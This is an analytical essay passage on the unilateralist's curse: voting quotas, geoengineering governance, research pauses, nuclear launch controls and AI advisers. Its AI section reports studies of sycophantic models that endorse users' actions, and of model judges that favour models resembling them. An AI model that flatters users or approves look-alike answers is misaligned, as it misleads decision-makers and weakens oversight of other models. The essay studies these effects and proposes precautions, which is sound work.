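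(p/(1 − p))^(2k − n).

The group should go ahead if these odds exceed the harm from acting wrongly divided by the benefit lost by wrongly holding back. In the five-actor example, each voter is right 84.1% of the time, so p/(1 − p) is about 5.3.

| Votes in favour | Odds that the step is good | Enough if a wrong step costs, relative to a missed one, up to |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.3 to 1 | 5.3 times as much |
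| 4 of 5 | 149 to 1 | 149 times as much |
| 5 of 5 | 4,190 to 1 | 4,190 times as much |

If a mistake would be more than about 4,190 times as bad as a missed opportunity, even a unanimous vote isn't enough to justify acting, and the group should refuse until it has better evidence. This could plausibly be true of steps that might destroy civilisation.

The quota should also rise if most proposals are bad. When only one in ten is good, the odds start at 9 to 1 against, and a three-to-two vote in favour can't overcome them even if the two mistakes are equally bad. The figures for four and five votes are much less robust than the figure for three, because they depend on several people having judged independently. If two voters share a source, odds of 149 to 1 can fall much closer to 5 to 1.

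When some voters are more reliable than others, the best rule gives them more weight. If an expert is right 90% of the time, the odds that the expert is right are 9 to 1. Two people who are each right 70% of the time provide combined odds of only about 5.4 to 1 when they agree, so the expert should outvote them both. But rival governments are unlikely to agree on which of them is the expert, which is a reason to give them equal votes. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich note that equal votes are also a natural choice when a group has to fix its rule before it knows who will serve.

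### Whether people vote as they believe

The calculations assume that people vote according to their own estimates. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove that, when all votes count equally, voting this way is rational for every voter only if the quota is the best one for a group whose members all vote this way.

The reason, as for a lone actor, is that your choice matters only when it decides the outcome. With a quota of three out of five, your vote matters only when the other four split evenly. Their opinions cancel out, so you should follow your own. Under unanimity, your vote matters only when all four others are in favour. If the two mistakes are equally bad, their four favourable judgements far outweigh your one unfavourable one, and the odds are 149 to 1 that the step is good. You should therefore vote for a step that you would reject on your own evidence. If everybody reasons this way, unanimous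 approval is much weaker evidence than it appears. Feddersen and Pesendorfer conclude that requiring a unanimous jury verdict can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and that a larger jury may convict more innocent people.

This is an objection to requiring unanimity when the stakes don't justify it. If a wrong step would do a thousand times as much harm as a missed one, odds of 149 to 1 in favor of acting aren't good enough, and the lone doubter should vote no. Unanimity is then the best quota, and honest voting is rational again.

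The jury experiment by Guarnaschelli and colleagues showed that real voters only partly follow this reasoning. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* reports that people also behave very differently when they vote one after another than when they all vote at the same time. A group that wants independent judgements should probably have everyone vote at once, since later voters may otherwise follow earlier ones.

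Talking before the vote seems to matter more than the exact number of votes required. *A rationale for unanimity in committees* (Breitmoser and Valasek, 2017) reviews experiments in which a straw poll or a chat beforehand largely removed the difference between majority rule and unanimity. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) identifies conditions under which jurors vote sincerely if they can communicate or face the possibility of a mistrial. Under those conditions, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. But a mistrial leaves both verdicts open, unlike a refusal to take a risky step. The nearest equivalent for a group considering such a step would be to postpone the decision and vote again.

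In Breitmoser and Valasek's own experiment, voters received a personal reward for voting for one of the options. Under majority rule, between 20% and 26% of participants behaved as free riders. They told the others that the evidence favoured the unrewarded option, hoping that enough of the others would vote for it, and then voted for the rewarded option themselves. This strategy couldn't work when the unrewarded option needed everyone's vote. Under that rule, the estimated share of free riders fell to zero and groups made better decisions.

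This could justify requiring a unanimous vote to take a step that is unpopular to support, such as a necessary but frightening climate intervention. But if officials gain prestige by voting for the step, restraint is the unrewarded option, and the same argument would require a unanimous vote to hold back. One "yes" would then be enough to go ahead, which is the unilateralist situation the vote was supposed to end.

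### Hold-outs and vetoes

A high quota also gives members bargaining power. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that a group should weigh the harm a decision does to those who oppose it against the time and effort needed to obtain more agreement. Under unanimity, the group needs every member's consent, so any member can demand something in return for it. A spoiler who withholds consent for this reason hasn't misjudged the step, so more discussion won't help.

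In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) let 17 groups of five choose their own quota in each of nine rounds. Each group then had to agree on a point on a grid. Members lost money for each unit of distance from their own favourite point, and the group paid for every vote its proposer collected. People wanted an average of 2.2 votes when distance cost little and votes cost a lot, and 3.7 when distance cost a lot and votes cost little. No group ever chose unanimity. Groups with lower quotas earned more, so people were right to want low quotas in this game, but nobody could lose more than the $30 they started the round with. The experiment is good evidence that people adjust a quota to the stakes, but little evidence of how high they would set it for an irreversible step.

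Giving one member a veto is an especially inefficient form of caution. Suppose a step needs three votes out of five and one member also has a veto. The veto reduces the chance of approving a step with V = −1 only from 3.1% to 1.9%, but raises the chance of missing one with V = +1 from 3.1% to 17%. Raising the quota to four instead would lead to a similar chance of missing the good step (18%), but would cut the chance of approving the bad one to 0.3%. The higher quota works better because it requires broad agreement instead of giving extra weight to one person's errors.

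States demand vetoes for reasons other than accuracy. In the Security Council's early years, the Soviet Union often used its veto to keep new members out of the United Nations, and Russia and China have since blocked resolutions on Syria. Great powers might not join a voting body without a veto. In that case, voting with vetoes should be compared with having no vote at all.

### When a loser won't comply

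A vote doesn't remove anyone's ability to act alone. Suppose five nations adopt a quota of three, but one of them intends to go ahead whenever its own estimate is positive. The chance that somebody takes a step with V = −1 then rises from 3.1% to 17%, or to about 29% if two nations intend to do this.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that letting such a nation vote may be unfair, because it would influence the others' decisions without giving up any freedom of its own, and that excluding it could encourage nations to accept the results of votes. In the five-nation example, its vote has no effect on whether the step happens. If it votes yes, it will act anyway. If it votes no, the step needs three of the other four, just as it would if they had excluded it and kept the same quota. Admitting it could still do harm by letting it claim a mandate for what it already planned to do. The others lose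 little by denying it a vote, but they should still want to hear its reasons, because it might know something they don't and might listen to theirs.

The problem would disappear if nobody could physically use the capability without the required number of votes. Otherwise, the losers have to comply voluntarily or face penalties. It should be easier to get everyone to promise to comply before anyone knows who will lose.

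Bostrom and colleagues would rather use institutions that already bind people than invent new procedures. After two controversial biology papers early this century, for example, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen submissions for dangerous information and take outside advice on publishing them. The agreement had no legal force but may have helped. National laws work less well for a step with global effects, because the same problem then arises between countries. If each country decides for itself whether to permit the step, the country with the most favorable view of it will permit it, and the effects will reach all the others.

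### Weitzman's rule for a free driver

So far, each vote has been evidence about a value that is the same for everyone. But cooling the planet would suit some countries better than others, so a country's vote would also express its interests. The economist Martin Weitzman (2015) worked out a voting rule for this case in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*.

In Weitzman's model, the citizens of each nation have a preferred amount of cooling, x, and the world gets a single amount, y. Producing it costs nothing. A citizen who gets too much loses λ(y − x), and one who gets too little loses (1 − λ)(x − y). λ lies between 0 and 1, and Weitzman sets it above one half because he thinks too much geoengineering is riskier than too little. Without any rules, the nation that wants the most cooling produces its preferred amount, and everyone else gets more than they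 want.

To find the amount with the smallest total loss, consider raising y very slightly. Everyone who already has enough loses λ per unit, and everyone who wants more gains 1 − λ. If F is the share of people who already have enough, the losses and gains balance when

λF = (1 − λ)(1 − F), which gives F = 1 − λ.

If λ is 3/4, the best amount is therefore one that a quarter of the world's people consider enough or too much, while three quarters want at least that much.

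Weitzman proves that a voting rule can reach this amount without anyone calculating it. An increase needs approval from at least a share λ of voters, while a decrease needs only 1 − λ. If λ is 3/4, for example, three quarters of voters must agree to turn the cooling up, but only one quarter to turn it down. At the best amount, neither those who want more cooling nor those who want less have enough votes to change it. Ordinary majority rule is the case where λ is 1/2.

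Suppose that twenty equally populous nations want 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and so on up to 1 degree of cooling. The free driver, the nation that wants the most cooling, would impose the full degree, while Weitzman's rule would stop at about a quarter of a degree. If we add up the losses of one representative citizen from each nation, the total is 7.1 under the free driver, 1.9 under the rule and 2.6 with no cooling. In this example, the world would be better off banning the technology than letting the free driver decide.

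The 3/4 comes from treating an excess as three times as bad as an equal shortfall, a value that Weitzman says he chose somewhat arbitrarily. In the model of the five judges, the same three-to-one ratio wouldn't raise the quota above three votes, because the judges are pooling evidence about one right answer and a narrow majority can make them quite confident. In Weitzman's model, people disagree because their interests differ, not because some of them are mistaken, so the losing side's losses count however many people outvote it. A group therefore needs to know whether it is settling a question of fact or a conflict of interests before it can choose a quota.

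The proof depends on strong assumptions, as Weitzman admits. It assumes that everyone has the same λ and that losses grow in proportion to the error, so two degrees too much is twice as bad as one. A country facing flooding gets no more weight per citizen than one facing mild discomfort. The model also assumes that other nations can't easily counteract the cooling. Finally, it treats reducing the cooling as safe, which may be wrong once a programme has run for decades, because stopping abruptly would let the suppressed warming return quickly.

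Weitzman imagines a global assembly with votes in proportion to population, an executive that can penalise violations and a court to settle disputes. He admits that he has no good explanation for why a country would join. His best argument is that cooling is so cheap that countries could skip the dispute over who pays, which they have to settle before they can agree on how much to cut emissions. But the country that wants the most cooling would give up its freedom to choose the amount itself for one vote among many, and in the model it gets nothing else in return.

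An assembly could also approve cooling in stages and vote again between them. Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2019), in *Collective Experimentation*, tested repeated votes with three-person groups considering a risky project that would benefit some members and harm others. Groups that held an intermediate vote did better overall, although theory predicted that they would do better without one, because a majority might use it to abandon a promising project too early. Participants were too optimistic about projects with little good news, and the extra vote stopped some of those projects. When only one member had good news, groups with the extra vote went ahead 22% of the time, compared with 36% for groups without it. They also adopted fewer of the projects that were worth adopting, 75% instead of 94%. Missing more good projects in order to stop more bad ones would make sense for an irreversible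 step, but not for an inexpensive trial.

### Geoengineering in 2026

No assembly of this kind exists. Kushnir (2026), in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, observes that the world hasn't decided whether to use the technology, and argues that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools that any decision would need. Better measurement would improve a vote. But work on the particles may also bring their use closer, so somebody should decide who approves the research as well as who approves the cooling.

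Experts differ on how many actors the vote would have to include. Weitzman cites an estimate that offsetting the warming projected for this century would cost around $8 billion a year, and infers that any determined country with a medium-sized economy could do it if nobody stopped it. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's conclusion that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature. Both could be right if the danger comes mainly from established governments. A vote would then be easier to organise, because there would be fewer parties to find and bring in.

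Private firms are more likely to increase the number of governments that can cool the planet than to cool it themselves. The start-up Stardust has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and wants governments as customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). The $75 million is less than 1% of one year's cost in Weitzman's estimate. But a government that could buy a finished system would no longer need years of its own research, during which other countries might notice and object.

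Make Sunsets, a much smaller company that sells "cooling credits", shows how national rules can fail. After it released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico, the Mexican government announced a ban on such experiments in January 2023. The company then launched balloons from Nevada. The amounts were far too small to affect the climate. Kloosterman (2026) reports in *What happened to Make Sunsets?* that the company had 13 months of cash left by December 2026. It may run out of money before any vote stops it, but a firm with richer backers would not face the same limit.

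Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, argues that states and private companies increasingly seem to be seeking a strategic edge from geoengineering, while its governance lags behind. If so, a rule designed to pool honest judgements of the common good would be the wrong one, because these actors are also pursuing their own advantage. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a closed meeting where researchers, advocates and funders discussed the field. Privacy may encourage the participants to speak frankly, but they can't represent the billions of people whose weather would change.

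### Two pauses by scientists

Scientists have sometimes agreed to hold back without a formal vote. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference in California in February 1975, where participants broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the research.

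Several things made this pause easier to keep. It lasted only about eight months, so nobody had to refrain for long or reconsider often. The public letter that called for it, by the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues, asked researchers to defer only particular kinds of experiment. Some of those calling for restraint wanted to do the work themselves, so others could hardly dismiss them as outsiders. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and many depended on public funding. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the outcome into rules for the researchers it funded, which gave the agreement a means of enforcement it had lacked. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that publicly funded scientists should take up such questions early, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field.

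The conference was a weaker example of how to choose who votes. Most of the participants were scientists, although the feared accidents could have harmed anyone. The narrow electorate probably made agreement quicker, but it also left out people who might have wanted stricter rules.

The problem is harder with mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that existing life uses. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, warned in the *Science* article *Confronting risks of mirror life* that mirror bacteria might evade the natural defences of people, animals and plants. They urged researchers not to create such bacteria, and funders not to support the work, unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe. Some of the 38 had hoped to make mirror organisms and gave up that goal.

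Nobody was able to make a mirror bacterium at the time, and the scientists thought it was at least a decade away. Researchers have so far given up relatively little by holding back, so the early success of restraint is weak evidence that it will last. A more serious test will come when researchers are close enough to want the credit for being first. Some related work, such as making mirror-image molecules for medicines, has benefits and doesn't require a living organism, so the pause also depends on people agreeing where acceptable research ends.

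If only those able to make mirror bacteria had a vote, scientists who have abandoned the work would also lose their say. That would leave the decision to the people who had kept going, as it did with the nations that developed the means to cool the planet.

The recombinant DNA pause ended at a conference that decided for everyone whether research could resume. The mirror life article instead requires compelling evidence of safety before the pause ends, but doesn't name anyone to judge whether that evidence exists. If each laboratory judges the evidence for itself, the most optimistic one will end the pause.

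## When the actors consult the same AI advisers

Laboratories deciding whether mirror bacteria are safe to make might all ask the same AI system. Its answer would bring their opinions closer together, making the most optimistic laboratory less likely to end the pause alone. But if the answer was wrong, the laboratories would tend to make the same mistake, and comparing their conclusions wouldn't expose it. Shared advice therefore weakens both the unilateralist's curse and its main remedy, pooling independent judgements.

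### Two opposite effects

The model of the curse can represent shared advice by splitting each actor's error into two parts:

error of actor i = √ρ × C + √(1 − ρ) × Pᵢ.

C is the part of the error that all actors share, such as a mistake by the adviser, and Pᵢ is the part specific to actor i. C and all the Pᵢ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each actor's total error still has a standard deviation of 1, so no actor is more or less reliable than before. The correlation between any two actors' errors is ρ (rho).

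Take a step with V = −1, which a naive actor will take if their error exceeds +1. Hold the common part fixed at some value c. Actor i then holds back if Pᵢ is below (1 − √ρ c)/√(1 − ρ). The private parts are independent, so the chance that all N actors hold back is F of that number, raised to the power N. Averaging over the possible values of c gives the chance that somebody acts:

P = 1 − ∫ F((1 − √ρ c)/√(1 − ρ))^N φ(c) dc,

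where φ is the density of the normal distribution.

If the actors average their estimates instead, their private errors mostly cancel but the common error remains. The average has an error with variance

ρ + (1 − ρ)/N,

so it wrongly favours the step with probability 1 − F(1/√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)). The table gives both results for twenty actors.

| Correlation (ρ) | Somebody takes a step with V = −1 | The average estimate favours it | Independent judges the twenty are worth |
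|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.8% | practically never | 20 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 2% | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 8% | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 43% | 13% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 1 |

Deciding together is still much safer than acting separately when ρ is 0.5, but the advantage disappears as ρ approaches 1. Twenty perfectly correlated actors take a bad step less often than twenty independent ones. But when they favour it, they all do, so no voting quota would stop them.

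Correlation also changes how cautious a lone actor should be. The silence of nineteen others is weaker evidence against acting if they all relied on one source. At ρ = 1 the twenty actors are in effect one, and the best action threshold falls from 1.84 to zero.

The last column follows from the variance of the average. The average of n independent estimates has variance 1/n, so N correlated judges are worth

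N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out this equivalence for dependent experts in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. However many judges join, they can never be worth more than 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 an unlimited crowd is worth two people. Ladha (1992) reached a more hopeful conclusion about voting in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes*, showing that a majority can still be more reliable than a typical member if the correlation is low enough.

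The table leaves out the main reason for taking advice, which is that it can make people more accurate. Suppose each of the twenty averages their independent estimate with that of an equally accurate adviser. If each has an independent adviser, the chance that somebody takes the bad step falls from 97% to 81%. If they all have the same adviser, it falls to 45%. However, with a shared adviser the group's average estimate favours the step about 2.5% of the time, while with independent advisers it practically never does.

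### How often language models make the same mistakes

Using different AI systems would preserve independence if the systems failed on different questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with two collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in a collection covering 71 models, compared with 33% expected by chance. The figures were 42% and 13% in the other collection, which covered 349 models. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

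The same researchers simulated a job market, which has the structure of a unilateralist situation because an applicant needs only one employer to say yes. Twenty firms each interviewed the quarter of applicants that their model ranked highest. If the rankings had been random and independent, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Applicants were much less likely to get a yes from any firm because the models ranked them similarly. Not all of this agreement was error, since some of the rejected applicants presumably suited the job badly.

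Accurate models often agree because they are often right. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right 81% of the time. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how much models agree beyond what chance would produce at their levels of accuracy, as a share of the maximum possible. They counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones were more alike by this measure, even when they came from different developers. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, after allowing for accuracy. A second model asked to check the first may therefore approve its answer because the two models are similar, rather than because the answer is good.

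Tests of newer models suggest that the problem remains. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

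Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied three more capable models from rival companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each picked the better of two responses more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

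These correlations concern right and wrong answers, whereas ρ in the table concerns errors in numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) is a closer match because it tests rough estimates of unknown quantities. On three of its four sets of questions, errors were correlated at about 0.9 between two answers from the same small model and about 0.6 between answers from different models. If twenty naive actors made errors like these when judging a step with V = −1, at least one would take it about 58% of the time when they used different models and about a third of the time when they all used the same one.

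Correlations this high don't always mean that the advisers share a flaw. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already settled, and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives for human forecasters. But when an event surprises everyone, every forecaster's error moves in the same direction, however sensible the forecasts were. More worryingly, all three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If actors asked such a model whether their step would succeed, they might all become too optimistic.

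A single correlation also can't show how often all the advisers fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 language models the same mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of them, about 2.5 times the rate that a statistical model with one common factor, like the one above, predicted from the correlation between pairs. This is based on only 17 problems, but it suggests that the table may understate the chance of a unanimous mistake.

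### Advisers that agree with the user

An adviser can also make people too confident by agreeing with them. Researchers use the term sycophancy for AI systems' tendency to flatter users and endorse what they already think. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared human judgements of personal dilemmas and other descriptions of people's behaviour with the responses of 11 models. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than humans did. In a set of online posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong, the models endorsed the writer's actions about half the time.

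In one of the study's experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI system. Those who talked to a sycophantic system rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted their system more.

This sort of advice is most harmful to actors who are trying to be careful. Suppose twenty actors with independent errors use the best threshold for a group of their size, 1.84. The chance that somebody takes a step with V = −1 is then about 4%. Now suppose each consults an assistant that raises the estimate of anyone who leans towards acting by half a standard deviation, and lowers the estimate of anyone who leans against it by the same amount. An actor then needs an original estimate of only 1.34 to cross the threshold, and the chance that somebody acts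 rises to about 18%. Lowering the sceptics' estimates doesn't offset this, because they wouldn't have acted anyway.

The same assistant would change nothing under the naive rule, since a positive estimate would stay positive. But people who ask for advice often describe something they want to do, so an assistant that endorses proposals may also raise the estimates of doubters. If it raised everyone's estimate by half a standard deviation at ρ = 0.5, the chance that at least one of twenty naive actors takes the bad step would rise from 65% to 85%, and the chance that their average estimate favours it would rise from 8% to 25%.

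The best evidence against this worry comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). The study gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 tasks, including investing money, predicting the stock market and contributing to a shared fund. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI system. The system gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, among people who started on opposite sides, those who chatted with the system ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected people to move further apart.

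The two studies are less contradictory than they seem, because they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI system with a more candid one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical system with no AI advice. A sycophantic adviser can be worse than a candid one but better than none, because it also supplies facts. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, AI advice made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. When the researchers made the system more sycophantic, it did less to bring opinions together, but it didn't push them significantly further apart than they were without a chat.

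Convergence should help with the curse, because it brings the most optimistic actor closer to everyone else. But participants also became more confident that they had made the best decision, even on tasks with no objectively correct answer. An actor waiting to feel 90% sure before taking an irreversible step might reach that threshold sooner without having learned much. The experiment used low-stakes decisions, so it can't show how large this effect would be for a government or a laboratory.

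### How good the advice is

Actors could reasonably accept some shared error if the advice was much better than their own judgement, as it often would be in forecasting. In 2026, the operators of the forecasting test ForecastBench found that the best AI systems had probably matched people with exceptional forecasting records, as they report in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

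Systems do much worse at judging which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built TASTE, a test in which a model reads two proposals for AI safety research and predicts which one experienced researchers prefer. The best model they reported, Fable 5, was right on 60% of the 92 pairs, and they estimated that a human expert would be right on 77%. Random guessing would score about 50%, and with so few pairs, 60% is weak evidence of any skill.

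The answers to forecasting questions become known within months, so developers can find and correct a system's errors. The TASTE scores measure agreement with experts, who could be mistaken, and no later result will show whether they were. Whether to take an irreversible step is usually more like a TASTE question than a forecasting question. An adviser may be good at estimating how soon a rival could build the same technology but poor at judging whether anyone should build it.

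Better advice would reduce the risk from each actor, which could partly make up for the larger number of actors. But the group can benefit only if it knows which questions its adviser is good at. Actors who trust an AI system because of its forecasting record could easily give too much weight to its opinion on the whole decision.

### One agent for everyone or one each

AI systems increasingly act for people as well as advise them. Twenty actors could share one agent that knows what they all want, or each could use their own. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared these two arrangements in 77 simulated scenarios where users had different goals but shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes.

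In all four settings, one agent serving everyone got better results for the group than a team of separate agents that could message each other. In the computing budget setting, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for the team and 7% for separate agents that couldn't communicate. Larger teams also left more of the work undone. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

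The group orders and bookings come closest to an irreversible step, because an agent could commit everyone before reading what the others wanted. In each scenario, one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. At least 94% of the time, somebody sent the request to the agent that made the commitment, but that agent had the message in front of it at the moment of commitment only 47% to 67% of the time.

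The researchers reran failed cases with a software rule that stopped an agent from checking out until it had read all its messages. With the rule, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of these cases, compared with 46% in reruns without it. Putting one agent in charge of checkout hardly helped.

The experiments don't measure the unilateralist's curse, because the users wanted different things and most failures came from poor coordination. But they show that a group can't count on separate agents to share what they know before one of them acts. A single agent avoids that problem, but it makes one judgement on everyone's behalf, so its mistakes have the same effect as perfectly correlated errors. Groups may not need to give up separate agents, since better instructions in the clinic raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%.

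### Taking advice without losing independence

The simplest precaution is for everyone to write down their own estimate, with reasons, before consulting an AI system. In the earlier example, twenty actors each averaged their own estimate with that of one shared adviser, and the group's average was then wrong about 2.5% of the time. If the group instead averaged the twenty original estimates and counted the adviser once, as a twenty-first judge, it would be wrong only about twice in a million. The information is the same in both cases, but the first method counts the adviser's error twenty times. (The improvement would be smaller in practice, because people who read the same journals don't start out independent.)

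Consulting several AI systems helps less than it seems to. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those of three models from one company. Adding five smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download, to six leading ones raised the panel's worth from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But different advisers are useful only if they are also accurate, and the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from rival companies.

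Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that makes this trade-off clear. If two advisers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

When two advisers each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. In tests of 15 models, choosing advisers from different model families lowered the correlation by about 0.10 and made little difference to how often both accepted a false claim. An actor who wants a different opinion will probably do better with a new measurement, or a human expert who hasn't seen the AI system's answer, than with another company's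 chatbot.

Asking for the case against the step also helps, preferably in a fresh conversation that doesn't reveal which answer the user hopes for. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, opinions converged more when the AI system gave a larger share of opposing arguments. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a related experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule. Examples chosen to fit their current guess made them more confident and less likely to find the rule than random examples did.

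Users can check for the most basic errors by asking separately whether the group should act and whether it should hold back. An adviser that answers yes to both must be wrong about one. Gorbett and colleagues use the same idea to detect shared errors without knowing the right answers, but it can't detect an adviser whose answers are consistent but wrong.

When several actors say they agree, the group should ask where each opinion came from before counting it. If the errors in twenty approvals have a correlation of 0.56, as the errors of the three leading models do, the approvals count for less than two independent ones. If most of the twenty actors would have been undecided without the adviser, the group has in effect heard one opinion, and should decide how much evidence to require on that basis.

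## Putting an irreversible capability under several keys

A vote against cooling the planet with aerosols can fail because the losing nations can still release their own. Joint custody would prevent this by making the capability physically unusable unless several independent key holders take part. A nation that lost the vote might be just as sure it was right, but it couldn't act alone because it would hold only one of the keys.

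### Nuclear weapons

The United States applies a two-person rule to its nuclear weapons. When a launch order reaches a Minuteman missile crew, two officers check its code against one in a sealed envelope. The envelope is in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one. If the codes match, the officers turn two launch keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another control centre has to do the same before the missiles will launch.

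A permissive action link is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that stops anyone, including a soldier or thief who has the weapon, from arming or launching it without the right code. Later versions encrypt settings that the warhead needs to explode properly, and some make the weapon misfire if anyone defeats its other protections. The owners still have to use the lock, though. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said the Air Force once set the Minuteman codes to all zeros, but the Air Force denies this.

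These precautions apply to the people who carry out an order, while the American president can give the order alone. The two officers check that the order is authentic but don't judge whether it is wise. Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him in 1975. In India, by contrast, a political council must authorise a nuclear attack collectively.

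Sole authority is much safer than letting every missile crew decide for itself, but it gives up the protection of a majority vote. Governments accept this partly because they fear that if a launch needed several officials, an enemy could prevent retaliation by killing enough of them. Britain goes further and leaves its submarine commanders sealed instructions in case the government is destroyed.

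### The submarine B-59

In a popular story about the Cuban missile crisis, one officer's refusal to consent prevented a nuclear launch. On 27 October 1962 American ships and aircraft were pursuing the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. According to The National Interest's *How One Russian Submarine During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, all the officers aboard had to approve its use. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire, and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, agreed. Vasily Arkhipov refused. (The same article says that Maslennikov's consent would normally have been enough, which is hard to square with a rule that everyone had to agree.)

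The witnesses' accounts differ. *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) includes the recollections of Vadim Orlov, who led B-59's radio intercept unit. Orlov remembered that while the submarine was still submerged, Savitsky shouted that they would "blast them now", but then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, said the danger came after B-59 had surfaced, according to the National Security Archive (2022). In his account, Savitsky thought the Americans were attacking and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway, so Savitsky couldn't get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back. The order never reached the officer in charge of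 the torpedo.

Neither Orlov nor Ketov saw the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in a 1997 speech he left out his part in it and mentioned a nuclear weapon only when citing a newspaper headline. He resented the story as an attack on the Soviet armed forces, so he had a reason to play it down. The commanders' draft report from December 1962 mentions no incident on B-59.

None of these three accounts describes a formal vote, and the National Security Archive says that in war the captain was certainly authorised to use his weapons, so B-59 is poor evidence that a rule requiring several officers' consent works. If Ketov was right, what helped was a senior colleague who had seen something the captain had missed, and some luck on the stairs. Arkhipov was aboard as the brigade's chief of staff. The three other submarines each carried a nuclear torpedo too, but did not have him aboard.

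### Dividing a secret

Information is harder to safeguard because one person can memorise or copy it. If five people each hold ten digits of a 50-digit code, losing one piece makes the code useless, while a thief with four pieces has only ten digits left to guess. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that avoids both problems. It uses the fact that two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola.

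Suppose the secret is 11, and any three of five people should be able to recover it. Choose two other numbers at random, say 8 and 2, and write the formula

f(x) = 11 + 8x + 2x².

Dividing each of f(1) to f(5) by 17 leaves remainders of 4, 1, 2, 7 and 16. Each person receives one of these shares, in order, and the formula is then destroyed.

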